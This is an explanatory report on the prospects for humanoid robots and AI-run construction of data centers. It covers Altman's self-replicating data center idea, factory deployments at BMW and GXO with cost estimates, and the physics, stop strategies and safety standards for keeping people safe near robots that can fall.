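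### Self-replicating data centers

Altman wants robots to build data centers as well as swap cables in them. On *Cheeky Pint*, he said people talk a lot about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI does AI research and produces a better AI, but "there's very little, relatively little talk about self-replicating data centers." AI-controlled robots would build data centers, which could run more AI to control more robots, which would then build more data centers. The purpose is to make "a lot of really cheap compute," and he expects demand for capable, inexpensive models to keep growing.

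"Self-replicating" is a loose description. A data center that fully copied itself would have to produce everything from refined copper to memory chips, as well as the robots. A partial version could still speed up construction, but the parts it could not make would limit how fast. If robots made 90 percent of the components, a shortage of the 10 percent that came from outside suppliers could delay the whole building.

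Hypothetical numbers show how much Collison's objection about permits and parts matters. Suppose a data center takes 24 months to build. Its critical path is the longest chain of tasks that must be done in order, so a delay in any of them delays the opening. On that path, site labor takes 7.2 months (30 percent), waiting for parts takes 9.6 months (40 percent), and permits and the grid connection take the remaining 7.2 months.

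If robots speed up site labor by a factor of *s*, and site labor makes up a fraction *f* of the critical path, the new building time is:

new time = old time × (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)

Robots that work twice as fast as people would cut the time to 20.4 months, a 15 percent reduction. Even robots that finished their work instantly would cut it only to 16.8 months, so the reduction can't exceed 30 percent. The same formula appears in computing as Amdahl's law, which limits how much a program speeds up when only part of it runs faster. The real reduction could be smaller, because a different chain of tasks may become the longest one once robots speed up the labor.

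Altman replied that robots could make the parts too. In the same example, if robot-run factories also halved the wait for parts, the project would be another 4.8 months shorter and take 12 months, half the original time. His answer therefore works for parts, but someone has to build and equip those factories first, which is presumably why he expected it to take so long. Permits and the grid connection would still take 7.2 months, more than half of the new total.

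The a16z partners' account of the market mostly supports Collison. They estimate that data centers will need about 44 gigawatts of new power by 2028, while the grid is expected to add roughly 25 gigawatts. Key components are booked until 2028, and leading memory makers said they would need three years to fill their existing orders. Altman has treated energy as the main constraint on making chips, according to the episode summary of Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025).

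Some shortages also have causes that robots cannot remove. When Collison asked why high prices had not brought more memory and chips to the market, Altman answered that "the invisible hand is failing right now." He said memory makers remain cautious because they remember nearly going bankrupt after building too many factories. Cheaper construction would reduce the amount they risk, but they would still have to believe that demand will last.

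The example understates the value of robots in one respect, because it covers a single site. If a country has enough electricians for only ten projects at a time, the eleventh has to wait no matter how quickly permits are issued. Robots that did part of the electricians' work would let more projects go ahead at once, even if each took almost as long as before. This could be important because electricians qualified for direct current are in short supply. The solar project at Hyperion offers another way for robots to help before they can handle cables, since new power generation is one of the things data centers lack most.

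## What do humanoid robots achieve in factories today?

A few humanoid robots already do production work in factories and warehouses, usually with two or three robots at a site doing one task at a time. The best-documented cases are a BMW car plant, where robots loaded sheet metal, and a warehouse of the American logistics company GXO, where they move plastic bins. We don't know how often people had to step in at either site, and GXO's chief executive says the company's humanoids do not yet pay for themselves. Most of the large numbers in the news are orders and factory capacity for 2027 and later.

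Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, estimates that buyers worldwide installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025, but that the number doing work is in the low thousands. Most of the others were for entertainment, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026).

### Why makers start in factories

Factory work is repetitive, so the robot policy has to learn only a few objects and movements. At BMW, for example, the same three pieces of sheet metal go onto the same fixture up to 430 times in a ten-hour shift. Engineers can see at once whether each attempt worked, and every attempt adds to the training data. As in a data center, the people nearby are trained employees, and the employer can keep them away from the robot. Agility, for example, has so far run its humanoid, Digit, inside safeguarded areas. Many plants also have technicians who already look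 after industrial robots and can restart a humanoid when it gets stuck.

Factories are also attractive customers because they already pay people to do the work and know what it costs. Even 1X, which designed its NEO robot for homes, has turned toward industry. In December 2025 it agreed to supply up to 10,000 NEOs by 2030 to portfolio companies of the investment firm EQT, 钛媒体 reports.

### Figure's robots at BMW

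BMW tried out two Figure 02 robots at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, according to Assembly Magazine (2025). The humanoids took over the workers' task of moving sheet-metal parts from a rack or bin to a welding fixture. A conventional robot arm still welded the parts and passed them on.

The most detailed account comes from the robots' maker, Figure. *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports an 11-month deployment in which the robots ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts. Torka's press release for BMW, *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, puts the deployment at ten months and confirms the total of 30,000 cars. The robots therefore loaded about three parts per car.

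The running time equals 125 ten-hour shifts, or 25 working weeks, which is shorter than "11 months" suggests. This fits Figure's remark about six months of daily running if one robot worked at a time and the earlier months were spent on testing.

BMW required a full cycle of 84 seconds, including 37 seconds for loading. The robots loaded 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours, which averages 72 parts an hour, or one set of three every 150 seconds. That is a little over half the rate needed if the line ran at the required speed without pause. The robots may not have been slow, since the line sometimes stops and the running time may include waiting.

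Figure aimed to load all three parts correctly in more than 99 percent of cycles and to need no human interventions during a shift, but it has not published the results. It acknowledges that the forearm broke down more often than any other part of the robot. The forearm holds motors, electronics and wiring in a small space, and it gets hot. For the next model, Figure 03, the company removed a circuit board and the moving cables from the wrist.

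Figure 03 is now at the same plant for a harder job called sequencing. Parts arrive unsorted in large containers, and the robot has to pick them out and place them in a cart in the order the assembly line needs them. It also pulls the cart, which requires it to grip and step at the same time. Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* (2026) calls this a first demonstration and gives no output data.

### Digit and Apollo at GXO

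At GXO's warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, Digit lifts plastic bins, called totes, from wheeled robots and puts them on a conveyor. The pilot began in late 2023, and GXO signed a multi-year rental agreement in June 2024, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). GXO says Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes there. That count is stronger evidence than one from the robot's maker because it comes from the customer.

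However, 100,000 totes is not many for more than two years. Over the roughly 590 working days since the rental agreement, it averages about 170 a day for the whole site, which a person moving one tote a minute would finish in under three hours. The real total may be well above 100,000, and the robots may not have worked every day. Agility's slides from October 2026 list three robots at GXO, but Nexithon Technologies points out that neither company has published the hours the robots worked or their hourly rate. Agility's accuracy figure of about 98 percent applies only "while on-task," so it excludes time when a robot stands still.

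Agility's other sites are small too. The bearing maker Schaeffler says it has three Digits in its American plants, while Agility's slides list eight. Toyota's Canadian subsidiary has contracted for seven and was installing three in April. In total, Agility reports nine committed facilities and more than 65,000 hours of operation. Quartz (2026) reported the same number of hours in June, so either Agility has not updated the figure or its fleet has added few hours since.

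Agility's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $174,362. Under its largest order, a robot will rent for about $100,000 a year, so that revenue would cover six months' rent on three or four robots. Agility describes its deployments as commercial and proven, but "commercial trials," the term The Robot Report used when the company announced its stock market listing, fits the revenue better.

GXO nevertheless wants more humanoids. It will put Digits in two more warehouses, in North Carolina and Tennessee, from early 2027. It has also signed a letter of intent with Apptronik, a Texas company which makes the Apollo humanoid. The two companies will run trials in working warehouses from 2027 and then deploy up to 1,000 Apollos over four years, but only if the robots meet agreed targets for productivity and safety, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to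 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

Apollo worked at 96 percent of the human baseline in warehouse tests that included kitting (gathering the items that belong in one set), according to 蕃新聞's *物流巨頭GXO擴大自動化 擬引進千台人形機器人* (2026). If Apollo could keep this up for whole shifts, speed would no longer be much of an objection to using it. The article does not give the length of the tests or the number of times people helped the robot.

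### Tesla, Boston Dynamics and the Chinese makers

Tesla has started "early production" of its Optimus humanoid in Fremont, California, and plans to ship robots to customers in 2027, first for industrial work (Owens, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*, 2026). Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the line could eventually build a million robots a year and would need "a year, maybe longer" to reach that rate. *Tesla Targets 1,000 Optimus Robots Produced Weekly In Rapid Production Ramp-Up* (Schurman, 2026) describes a nearer target of 1,000 robots a week, about a twentieth of that rate. Tesla's October update gave no production target (EconoTimes, *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target*, 2026). These production figures don't show how much work Optimus does in Tesla's plants.

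GlobalFoundries will be the first chipmaker to test Atlas, the humanoid robot from Hyundai-owned Boston Dynamics, starting in early 2027, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Le robot humanoïde Atlas de Boston Dynamics sera testé dans une usine* (2026). Altman wants robots to run chip factories, so the results could be the most relevant evidence yet on whether that part of his plan is feasible.

Chinese companies ship the most humanoids. Helen Fang, an analyst at HSBC, expects China's shipments to roughly triple from 2025 to 2026. Fang estimates that about half the demand comes from factories, 30 percent from government and private programs, and 20 percent from exhibitions and demonstrations. In July, executives at the Shanghai company AgiBot said large-scale commercial use would begin in 2026, according to China Daily's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026).

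UBTech opened a plant in Liuzhou on September 12 that is meant to build more than 10,000 legged and wheeled robots a year, according to Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes* (2026). Agility's plant in Oregon has a similar planned capacity, but the company had built only about ten of its newest robots by November. Capacity is therefore a poor guide to how many robots are at work. Parvez mentions that the carmaker XPENG is also developing a humanoid, but that isn't evidence of factory output.

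The most impressive Chinese result comes from a short trial. Nexithon Technologies reports that PIABOT's G2 robot completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error and reduced the cycle for a seat-belt component from 18 seconds to 12.9. That is one task every 12.6 seconds, with almost no time for pauses. Eight hours is too short to measure how often the robot breaks down over months of use, which is how Figure found its forearm problem.

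The table covers work that robots have already done.

| Robot | Site and task | Robots | Duration | Output | Interventions | Who supplied the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 02 | BMW, South Carolina: loading sheet metal | 2 | 11 months, with 1,250+ running hours | 90,000+ parts | Target of zero per shift; result not published | Figure; BMW confirms the number of cars |
| Digit | GXO, Georgia: moving totes | 3 | Under contract since June 2024 | 100,000+ totes | Not published | GXO for the totes, Agility for the robots |
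| Digit | Schaeffler, American plants | 3 or 8 | In use by December 2025 | Not published | Not published | Schaeffler says 3, Agility 8 |
| Apollo | Warehouse tests, including kitting | Not published | Not published | 96% of the human baseline | Not published | Foreign press, as summarized by 蕃新聞 |
| G2 | Trial that included a seat-belt component | Not published | 8 hours | 2,283 tasks | No errors; interventions not published | Nexithon Technologies |

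### What a factory demands in return

The first requirement is a steady cycle time. On an assembly line, each station has to finish before the next one can start, so a slow robot holds up the people and machines after it. Delays matter less in a warehouse because totes can wait in a queue.

A factory robot has to be very reliable. Even with a 99 percent success rate, it would fail about four times in a shift of 430 cycles. At BMW, each failure could have meant a badly placed part and a call for help. The robot could have met Figure's accuracy target and still missed the target of zero interventions, unless it detected and corrected its own mistakes. Uptime, the share of scheduled time in which the robot is ready to work, also matters. A robot that needs five minutes of help every hour loses 8 percent of its time and takes up the helper's time too.

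The humanoid robot Figure 02 weighs 70 kilograms and can carry 20 kilograms, according to BMW Group. Agility's next robot, Digit 5, weighs 129 kilograms, and Agility says it will lift 22.7 kilograms repeatedly. Many boxes and car parts weigh less than that.

Battery life has been a weak point of legged robots because they use power even to stand. Agility is aiming for 90 minutes of work followed by a nine-minute charge. A robot that repeated this cycle all day would work for almost 22 hours, and Agility promises more than 20. These are design targets for a robot that will not be generally available until the end of 2027.

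### What does an hour of robot work cost?

A simple calculation shows which of these demands matter most. Take the purchase price *P*, the service life in years *L*, and the yearly costs of maintenance *M* and supervision *S*. Divide the yearly total by the useful hours *H*, then adjust for the robot's speed *r*, where 1 means as fast as a worker:

cost of one worker-hour of output = (*P*/*L* + *M* + *S*) / (*H* × *r*)

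Suppose a robot costs $100,000 and lasts five years, or $20,000 a year, and maintenance costs another $15,000 a year. The plant runs two eight-hour shifts 250 days a year, or 4,000 hours, and the robot does useful work for 75 percent of that time, or 3,000 hours. One technician at $40 an hour looks after ten robots, so supervision costs $16,000 a year per robot. The total is $51,000 a year, or $17 for each useful hour. If the robot works at 60 percent of a person's speed, the work a person does in an hour costs about $28 when the robot does it, slightly less than a worker who costs $30 an hour in wages and benefits.

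All these inputs are hypothetical, and the result changes a lot when they do:

| Change to the example | Cost of one worker-hour of output |
|---|---|
| None | $28 |
| Robot costs half as much | $23 |
| Robot works as fast as a person | $17 |
| Plant runs one shift instead of two | $48 |
| One technician for every two robots | $64 |

If a technician can look after only two robots, as might happen in a pilot, supervision becomes the largest cost. Each worker-hour of output would then cost $53 even if the robot were free. A control policy that rarely needs help could make such a robot competitive, but cheaper hardware would not. The lack of intervention counts is therefore a serious gap in the evidence.

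Agility has an order for 1,000 Digit 5 robots worth more than $300 million over three years, or about $100,000 per robot per year. If each robot works at 60 percent of a worker's speed, it would need to do about 5,600 useful hours a year to match the cost of a worker at $30 an hour. That is more than 15 hours every day, including weekends, before the customer pays for any supervision of its own. The fast-charging battery is therefore essential to Agility's business. The order also depends on technical milestones, and the customer is a related party, so it is weaker evidence of demand than its size suggests.

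Agility estimates that a Digit robot pays for itself in about 1.1 years, according to Paradi Lab, an investor's post about the company's slides. Patrick Kelleher, GXO's chief executive, said that GXO has not yet earned a return on its humanoids and expects one in a couple of years. Kelleher's account deserves more weight because he isn't selling robots and can judge them by their work in a real warehouse. The two accounts may differ because Agility is describing a future robot that works around the clock rather than the ones GXO has now.

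For the BMW pilot, Holm (2026) estimated a cost of $104 per robot-hour, about double that of a worker, and $8.67 per car. These estimates are consistent only if each of the two robots ran for 1,250 hours. If 1,250 hours was the total for both, as Figure's account suggests, the hourly cost doubles to about $208. A larger fleet would spread development costs over more robots, so neither figure is a forecast of that fleet's costs.

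### Would a simpler robot do the same work?

Skeptics object that most of these jobs need arms, not legs. At Flowery Branch, a wheeled robot brings the tote and a conveyor takes it away, so Digit only has to move it from one to the other. A fixed arm could do that, and two arms on a wheeled base could do jobs that involve moving around, as in a data center. UBTech itself makes wheeled models, and nearly all of Skild's revenue comes from manipulation, which also supports the objection.

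GXO's purchases partly support the skeptics. From early 2027 it will also introduce self-driving pallet movers, robot arms and automatic sorting systems at major American sites, 蕃新聞 reports. Kelleher wants better robot hands more than athletic robots, according to *GXO CEO* (Brady, 2026). Specialized machines can also pay off quickly. Aitu's sewing robots, which separate pieces of fabric with a 97 percent success rate, are estimated to pay for themselves in 18 months.

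The makers argue, as Altman does, that a humanoid can take a worker's place without any rebuilding. A fixed arm needs a foundation, a feeder that positions the parts, and an engineer to set it up again when the product changes. Figure argues that fixed automation cannot do the sequencing job, because the parts lie differently each time and the robot has to pull a heavy cart between picks. A humanoid could also do one job in the morning and another in the afternoon, so it would spend more hours doing useful work.

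Changing positions are a good argument for cameras and a trained policy, but a wheeled robot can have both. Pulling a cart does not obviously require legs either. The claim that nobody has to rebuild anything is only partly true today, because a plant that fences off an area for Digit has changed its layout. No published record shows one humanoid switching between several jobs at a customer's site. The makers' case will be much stronger if Figure 03 handles sequencing for months, or if Agility can remove the barriers around Digit.

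### Jobs and unions

The deployments so far are too small to have had a measurable effect on factory employment. One person working at BMW's required pace would need about 700 hours, roughly a third of a working year, to load the 30,000 sets of parts that the robots loaded. GXO employs about 150,000 people and has three Digit robots in Georgia. Even 1,000 Apollos would be one robot for every 150 employees.

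BMW calls humanoids a complement to its existing automation and wants them for monotonous, physically demanding or dangerous work. It says it aims to protect employees and use their skills better. This is plausible, because loading sheet metal all day is hard on the body. But BMW has not published what happened to the people who used to load the fixture or whether they welcomed the change.

The effect on jobs depends on the same numbers as the cost. If one technician supervises two robots that each work at 60 percent of a person's speed, the robots save hardly any labor, and the plant has replaced a loader with a better-paid technician. If one technician supervises ten, the robots do the work of six people while they are running. With fewer interventions, each technician could supervise more robots, which would make the robots more profitable and a greater threat to jobs.

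The clearest union response has been to Hyundai's plan to use Atlas in its car plant near Savannah, Georgia, from 2028. In January 2026, Hyundai's South Korean union said that not a single robot would enter the workplace without an agreement between labor and management. This shows that a company with a strong union may have to negotiate before it can deploy robots, even if they work well. It is not evidence that humanoids have replaced any workers, because the union was objecting to a plan.

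### What other companies' records mean for OpenAI

These records are a reasonable guide to how long each stage takes. Figure had its robot on a working assembly line within ten months of first running it. If OpenAI has a working prototype at its 2027 demonstration and moves as fast as Figure did, it could have a robot in a factory or data center in 2028. Spreading to more sites has taken much longer. Digit will reach a second GXO warehouse more than three years after GXO first piloted it.

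These results are a weaker guide to how well OpenAI's robot will work. Altman is betting on a better "brain", which could pay off because, as the cost example shows, a robot that makes fewer mistakes needs less supervision. Results from other companies' robots with weaker models cannot rule this out. But a good general model does not yet guarantee factory reliability. A model released in April 2026 by Physical Intelligence, an American company that makes models for robots, succeeded about 85.6 percent of the time on some tasks, compared with 90.9 percent for professional robot operators, 钛媒体 reports. Those tasks differ from BMW's, so the result is only loosely comparable with Figure's 99 percent target, but the gap is large.

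Better AI also would not have prevented every problem at BMW. Figure learned by running its robot day after day that it had to redesign the forearm because of its wiring and heat. OpenAI has not yet published any such experience with a complete robot. Its data collection offers some practice, since its job advertisement for a manager of that work lists tracking cycle time, throughput and downtime, as a factory manager would. But OpenAI only loses a recording when a cycle is missed there, without stopping a customer's line.

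## How can a robot that may fall be made safe near people?

For now, people are kept safe mostly by keeping them away from the robot. A two-legged robot stays upright only while its motors are working, so an emergency stop that cuts the power can drop it onto the person the stop was meant to protect. Engineers can partly address this with measures such as controlled stops, sensors that detect people, having the robot sit down, and softer bodies. None of these gives a walking robot the certified reliability of an ordinary factory arm's emergency stop, and the international safety standard for balancing robots is still a draft.

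### Why cutting the power makes things worse

A factory arm is bolted to the floor, and brakes lock its joints when the power goes off, so it stays where it is. A humanoid has a high center of mass over two small feet and relies on dynamic stability, meaning it stays up only by measuring its tilt many times a second and moving its joints to correct it. If the power goes off, it can fall, as a person does when they faint.

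A humanoid's safe state is standing still, and its sensors, motors and software must all keep working to maintain it, even if a fault in one of them caused the stop. Conventional machine safety, by contrast, assumes that a machine without power is harmless. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this mismatch the "fail-passive gap."

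The four Siemens engineers compared a humanoid with a standard emergency stop in which two heavy-duty switches cut the power. The calculated chance that the switches fail dangerously is about 1.45 in a billion per hour. The engineers could assess a humanoid's safety system in the same way up to the moment it sends the stop command, but they had no failure rate for the robot's response to that command.

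A robot with two arms on a wide wheeled base avoids most of the danger of falling because it can stand without power. Legged humanoids are less predictable and riskier near people than similar machines on wheels, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). This is another reason to prefer wheels on the flat floors of a data center.

### How hard and how fast does a robot fall?

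OpenAI has not published its robot's weight, so take a hypothetical robot of 60 kilograms with its center of mass 0.9 meters above the floor. If it topples and its center of mass ends up 0.1 meters above the floor, the drop is 0.8 meters. The energy released is mass times gravity times height:

*E* = 60 × 9.8 × 0.8 ≈ 470 joules

The same robot walking at 1 meter per second has only 30 joules of kinetic energy. Agility's Digit 5, at 129 kilograms, would release about 1,000 joules in a drop of the same height. A person underneath would not absorb all of a fall's energy, because some goes into the floor and the robot's joints. But absorbing 470 joules within 5 centimeters takes an average force of 9,400 newtons, about the weight of a small car.

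To estimate the time, treat the robot as a rigid pole that pivots at the feet, with all its mass at the center of mass. For small angles, a starting tilt *θ*₀ grows as:

*θ*(*t*) ≈ *θ*₀ cosh(*t*/*τ*), where *τ* = √(0.9/9.8) ≈ 0.3 seconds

If the robot starts falling at a tilt of 5 degrees, it reaches only about 13 degrees after half a second, but it hits the floor after about 1.1 seconds. A push would make it fall faster. If the power fails and the knees fold, the center of mass could drop the 0.8 meters in as little as 0.4 seconds.

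A falling robot leaves little time for a warning. One fall predictor, from *SafeFall* (2025), recognizes a coming fall more than 0.4 seconds ahead. People need roughly a quarter of a second to react, so someone standing close could take perhaps part of a step, but a robot 1.8 meters tall can land almost 2 meters from its feet. The prediction is more useful for protecting the robot, which can respond at once, than for warning the person beside it.

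### Stopping without falling

Machine safety standards distinguish a category 0 stop, which cuts power immediately, from a category 1 stop, which keeps power on until the machine has come to rest and then cuts it. Agility has given Digit a category 1 stop, which keeps its actuators powered until it has stopped without falling over, according to heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*.

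A standing robot would still fall when its power went off, so it needs a posture it can hold without power, which sitting or kneeling can provide. A lower posture also reduces the energy of any fall. With its center of mass 0.3 meters above the floor, the 60-kilogram robot could release at most about 180 joules. Digit 5 can sit down when it detects a person, and Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, describes a promotional video in which it drops to its knees as someone comes around a corner. But getting down takes time, the folding legs could trap a person's foot, and a kneeling robot may block an aisle that people need in an emergency.

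Ding and colleagues worked out how long a standing stop takes with a Unitree G1, a small Chinese humanoid. The robot carried cubes along a conveyor in a work area of 3 by 1.5 meters. A row of light beams, called a light curtain, covered the open side. When a person or the robot broke a beam, a safety controller sent a wireless stop command. Detecting the person and delivering the command normally took about a tenth of a second, and the robot then took another 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to stop.

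They put the worst case at about 1.1 seconds, roughly as long as the fall in the example. By their own figures, it would be nearly 1.3 seconds if the wireless delay reached the system's maximum. They also cut the communication link twelve times, and each time the robot was standing stably within 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging, but twelve trials are too few to show that failures are rare.

How quickly the robot can safely stop also depends on when it receives the stop command. With both feet on the ground, it can slow down quickly. In the middle of a step, it first has to put the swinging foot in the right place, and braking too hard can tip it over.

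A humanoid robot cannot stop safely from some positions. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to estimate whether a humanoid can still stop safely. They simulated stops from many positions and concentrated on borderline cases, since most ordinary positions are easy. The network can trigger a stop before the robot moves into a position from which it would fall.

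*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) adds a choice between stopping and falling. The system tries to stop only if two separate estimates both predict success. Otherwise it switches the joints to damping, so they resist movement as the robot falls. In simulation, the stopping policy succeeded in 96.4 percent of 179,650 attempts, which started from recorded human movements such as walking and turning. The success rate stayed above 94 percent at speeds below 2 meters per second, but stopping was much less reliable at 2 to 3 meters per second.

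That is impressive for such varied starting positions, and a robot that walks slowly should do better, but it still means one failure in about 28 attempts. A factory expects more reliability from a safety device, although this figure can't be compared directly with the 690 million hours for the two switches because it is measured in attempts, not hours. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that Digit's safety controller meets performance level d, the second-highest of five reliability grades. The rating covers the controller's safety functions and doesn't guarantee that the robot will stay upright.

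### Keeping people at a distance

A safeguarded area is the most dependable protection because it works even if the robot falls. Fences and locked gates keep people out physically. A light curtain leaves the way open, so it has to be far enough from the robot for the robot to stop before a person reaches it. The ISO 13855 standard gives the minimum distance:

*S* = *K* × *T* + *C*

Here *K* is the person's assumed speed, 1.6 meters per second for walking, and *T* is the total stopping time. *C* allows for how far a hand can reach through the beams before they detect it, and it can be zero if the beams are close together. With the 1.1 seconds that Ding and colleagues calculated, *S* is about 1.8 meters. If the robot may be walking toward the person at 1 meter per second, *S* must increase by at least 1.1 meters, to 2.9 meters, which is almost the full length of Ding and colleagues' work area.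 Limiting where and how fast the robot walks reduces this distance. The formula also assumes that the robot stops without falling. If it topples, it can reach a person who is almost its own height away.

Barriers also take up a lot of space. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, said nobody can put 150 robots into a warehouse if each needs a "10-by-20 plexiglass set of walls." If Diez meant feet, 150 enclosures would cover 30,000 square feet (about 2,800 square meters). And a robot behind a wall can't take over work in an aisle that people use.

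Speed and separation monitoring uses sensors instead of a wall. The sensors measure the distance to each person, and the robot slows down as someone approaches and stops before they get too close. Factories already use this method with robot arms. A humanoid has to finish stopping or sitting down while the person is still too far away for the robot to fall on, so it needs to detect people from farther away than an arm does.

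Agility plans to make Digit 5 safe near people with sensors that detect them, lights and sounds that signal the robot's movements, and a separate safety controller that can stop it, according to 凤凰网's *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026). Because the controller is separate, it should still be able to stop the robot when the AI that plans its movements makes a mistake. Koetsier's *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (2026) reports that Agility is also working with FORT Robotics on a handheld stop button and on sensors outside the robot. A sensor on the wall could alert the robot to a person hidden from its cameras behind a shelf.

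Agility expects to give some customers early access in the first half of 2027. Until the robot has worked for months in ordinary traffic, its safety near people remains a design goal. How often it stops will also matter, because a robot that sits down whenever someone walks past may be safe but do too little work to pay for itself.

### Limits on contact

Another approach allows a robot to touch people but limits the force of contact. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification published in 2016, lists the highest acceptable force and pressure for different parts of the body, based largely on when people begin to feel pain. For the chest, it allows 140 newtons if the robot presses or clamps the person and 280 newtons for a brief impact.

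The force limit also implies a speed limit. In a simple model, the body part is a spring and the collision must not compress it too far:

*v* = *F* / √(*μk*), where 1/*μ* = 1/*m*(robot) + 1/*m*(person)

*F* is the force limit, *k* is the stiffness of the body part, and the two masses are those that take part in the collision. For the chest, the specification uses a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per meter and a mass of 40 kilograms. An arm with an effective mass of 5 kilograms could hit the chest at up to 0.84 meters per second without exceeding the force limit. If the whole 60-kilogram robot walked into someone, the maximum speed would be 0.36 meters per second. In the toppling example, the robot's center of mass reaches about 4 meters per second, far above both speeds, so force limits can make everyday contact with an arm acceptable but not a fall.

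The model also shows why a lighter robot is safer. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) recommends reducing the robot's inertia in the direction of a likely collision, for example by choosing different joint positions, so that the robot can move faster within the same limits. But lifting heavy objects takes strong motors and a large battery, which add weight. Digit 5, which is meant to work near people, weighs about twice as much as an earlier Digit.

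Makers have to build these limits, including a speed limit, into the robot itself so that they apply even when a person is controlling it. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) describes a test in which engineers drove Pepper, a humanoid on wheels, into force-measuring devices at 0.3 meters per second. In its teleoperated mode, Pepper moved faster and exceeded the acceptable force.

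Soft covers help by spreading a blow over a larger area and a longer time. In *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026), protectors on a PM01 humanoid reduced the median pressure of its impacts with the ground by 42 percent, from 19.5 to 11.3 megapascals. That is still almost five times the 2.4 megapascals that ISO/TS 15066 allows for a brief blow to the breastbone. The pressure on a person could be lower because a body is softer than a floor, but the experiment was about protecting the robot, not people.

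The same is true of most research on falling well. In SafeFall's simulations, the robot pulls in its legs so that its lower body lands first, and it extends an arm to shield its head. That arm could hit someone nearby. A fall controller for a workplace would also have to detect where people are and direct the fall away from them.

### Pinched fingers, dropped loads and battery fires

Falls are only part of the danger. *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) sorts 126 recorded events between people and humanoids into twelve types. The two largest groups are falls onto a person (18 events) and blows from an arm or torso (15). Others include crushing or pinching during a handover (12) and dropped objects or tools (11). These counts don't measure how often such events happen per hour of work, but they suggest that a robot that never fell would still need several other protections.

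A robot's elbows, knees and hips can trap a finger as they bend. Designers can cover the gaps or leave enough space in them for a finger. The force limit is lower for clamping than for a brief blow because the pressure continues and the person can't move away. Cutting the power may not release the finger, since a joint with a high gear ratio or a locked brake can stay closed, so someone needs a safe way to open it by hand.

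A dropped load can carry as much energy as a falling robot. Digit 5 can lift 22.7 kilograms and work at heights of up to 2.2 meters. A full load dropped from that height would hit the floor with about 490 joules of energy, slightly more than the toppling robot in the example. A gripper that stays closed without power prevents some of these accidents. Keeping heavy loads low prevents more and also makes the robot less likely to tip over.

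A battery remains dangerous after an emergency stop. If a fall crushes a lithium-ion cell, the cell can overheat, set off neighboring cells and release flammable, toxic gas. A hypothetical one-kilowatt-hour battery stores 3.6 million joules, thousands of times the energy of the fall. A strong case, temperature sensors and a charging area away from exits reduce the risk. The robot can also learn to protect the battery as it falls. *Robot Crash Course* (2025) trained a falling policy in simulation, weighting impacts on the battery five times as heavily as impacts on other parts.

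### Which safety standards apply?

No finished standard fully covers a humanoid that works in a factory or data center. ISO, the international standards organization, says in the proposal for a new standard that its rules for industrial robots don't deal with the risks of moving around, its rules for driverless trucks exclude robots that balance, and its rules for personal care robots don't apply to industry.

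| Standard | What it covers | Status | Limitation for a balancing humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, parts 1 and 2 | Industrial robots and their installation | New edition in 2025 | Assumes that a robot is safe once it stops or loses power |
| ISO/TS 15066 | Force and pressure limits for contact | Published in 2016; the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 took over its main content | Cannot make a fall acceptable |
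| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Published | Excludes robots that balance actively |
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots | Published | Does not cover industrial workplaces |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that balance actively | Committee draft as of June 2026 | Unfinished, and limited to industrial sites |

The most important standard for humanoids, ISO 25785-1, is still being developed. In June 2026, an ISO committee was reviewing the draft, and national standards bodies still have to vote on it. It covers legged robots and robots that balance on wheels, in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It doesn't cover homes, so it won't settle what a robot must do around children and pets. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls. A humanoid that people steer remotely all the time could therefore be excluded, even though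 it would be just as heavy.

A second part, on installing such robots at a customer's site, will follow separately. Automation World reports that Agility proposed the new standard. The company knows the problems well, but it also benefits if the standard suits its own design.

In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with standards or cybersecurity. Poor cybersecurity is also a physical risk if the stop command travels over a wireless network, since an attacker could block the command or trigger stops at bad moments.

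### What does the law require?

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. In the United States, the main duty falls on employers, who must by federal law keep workplaces free of recognized hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has no standard specifically for robots, but its general machine-guarding rules apply to them. Inspectors can cite a voluntary standard as evidence that an industry knew about a hazard. California enforces its own workplace safety rules, which would apply to OpenAI's robotics laboratories there.

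OSHA also requires employers to disconnect and lock out a machine's power before maintenance if the machine could start unexpectedly. Someone would first have to seat a humanoid or hang it from a frame so that it doesn't fall when the power is cut. A 2026 addition to R15.08, an industry standard for mobile robots, sets out what users must do to operate them safely, according to the American National Standards Institute.

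The European Union gives more responsibility to the manufacturer. Its Machinery Regulation applies from January 20, 2027, and replaces a directive from 2006. Before putting a robot on the market, a manufacturer must assess the risks, meet the regulation's safety requirements and document how it did so. The rules also cover robots that a company builds for its own use, so they would apply even if OpenAI used its robots only in its own European data centers.

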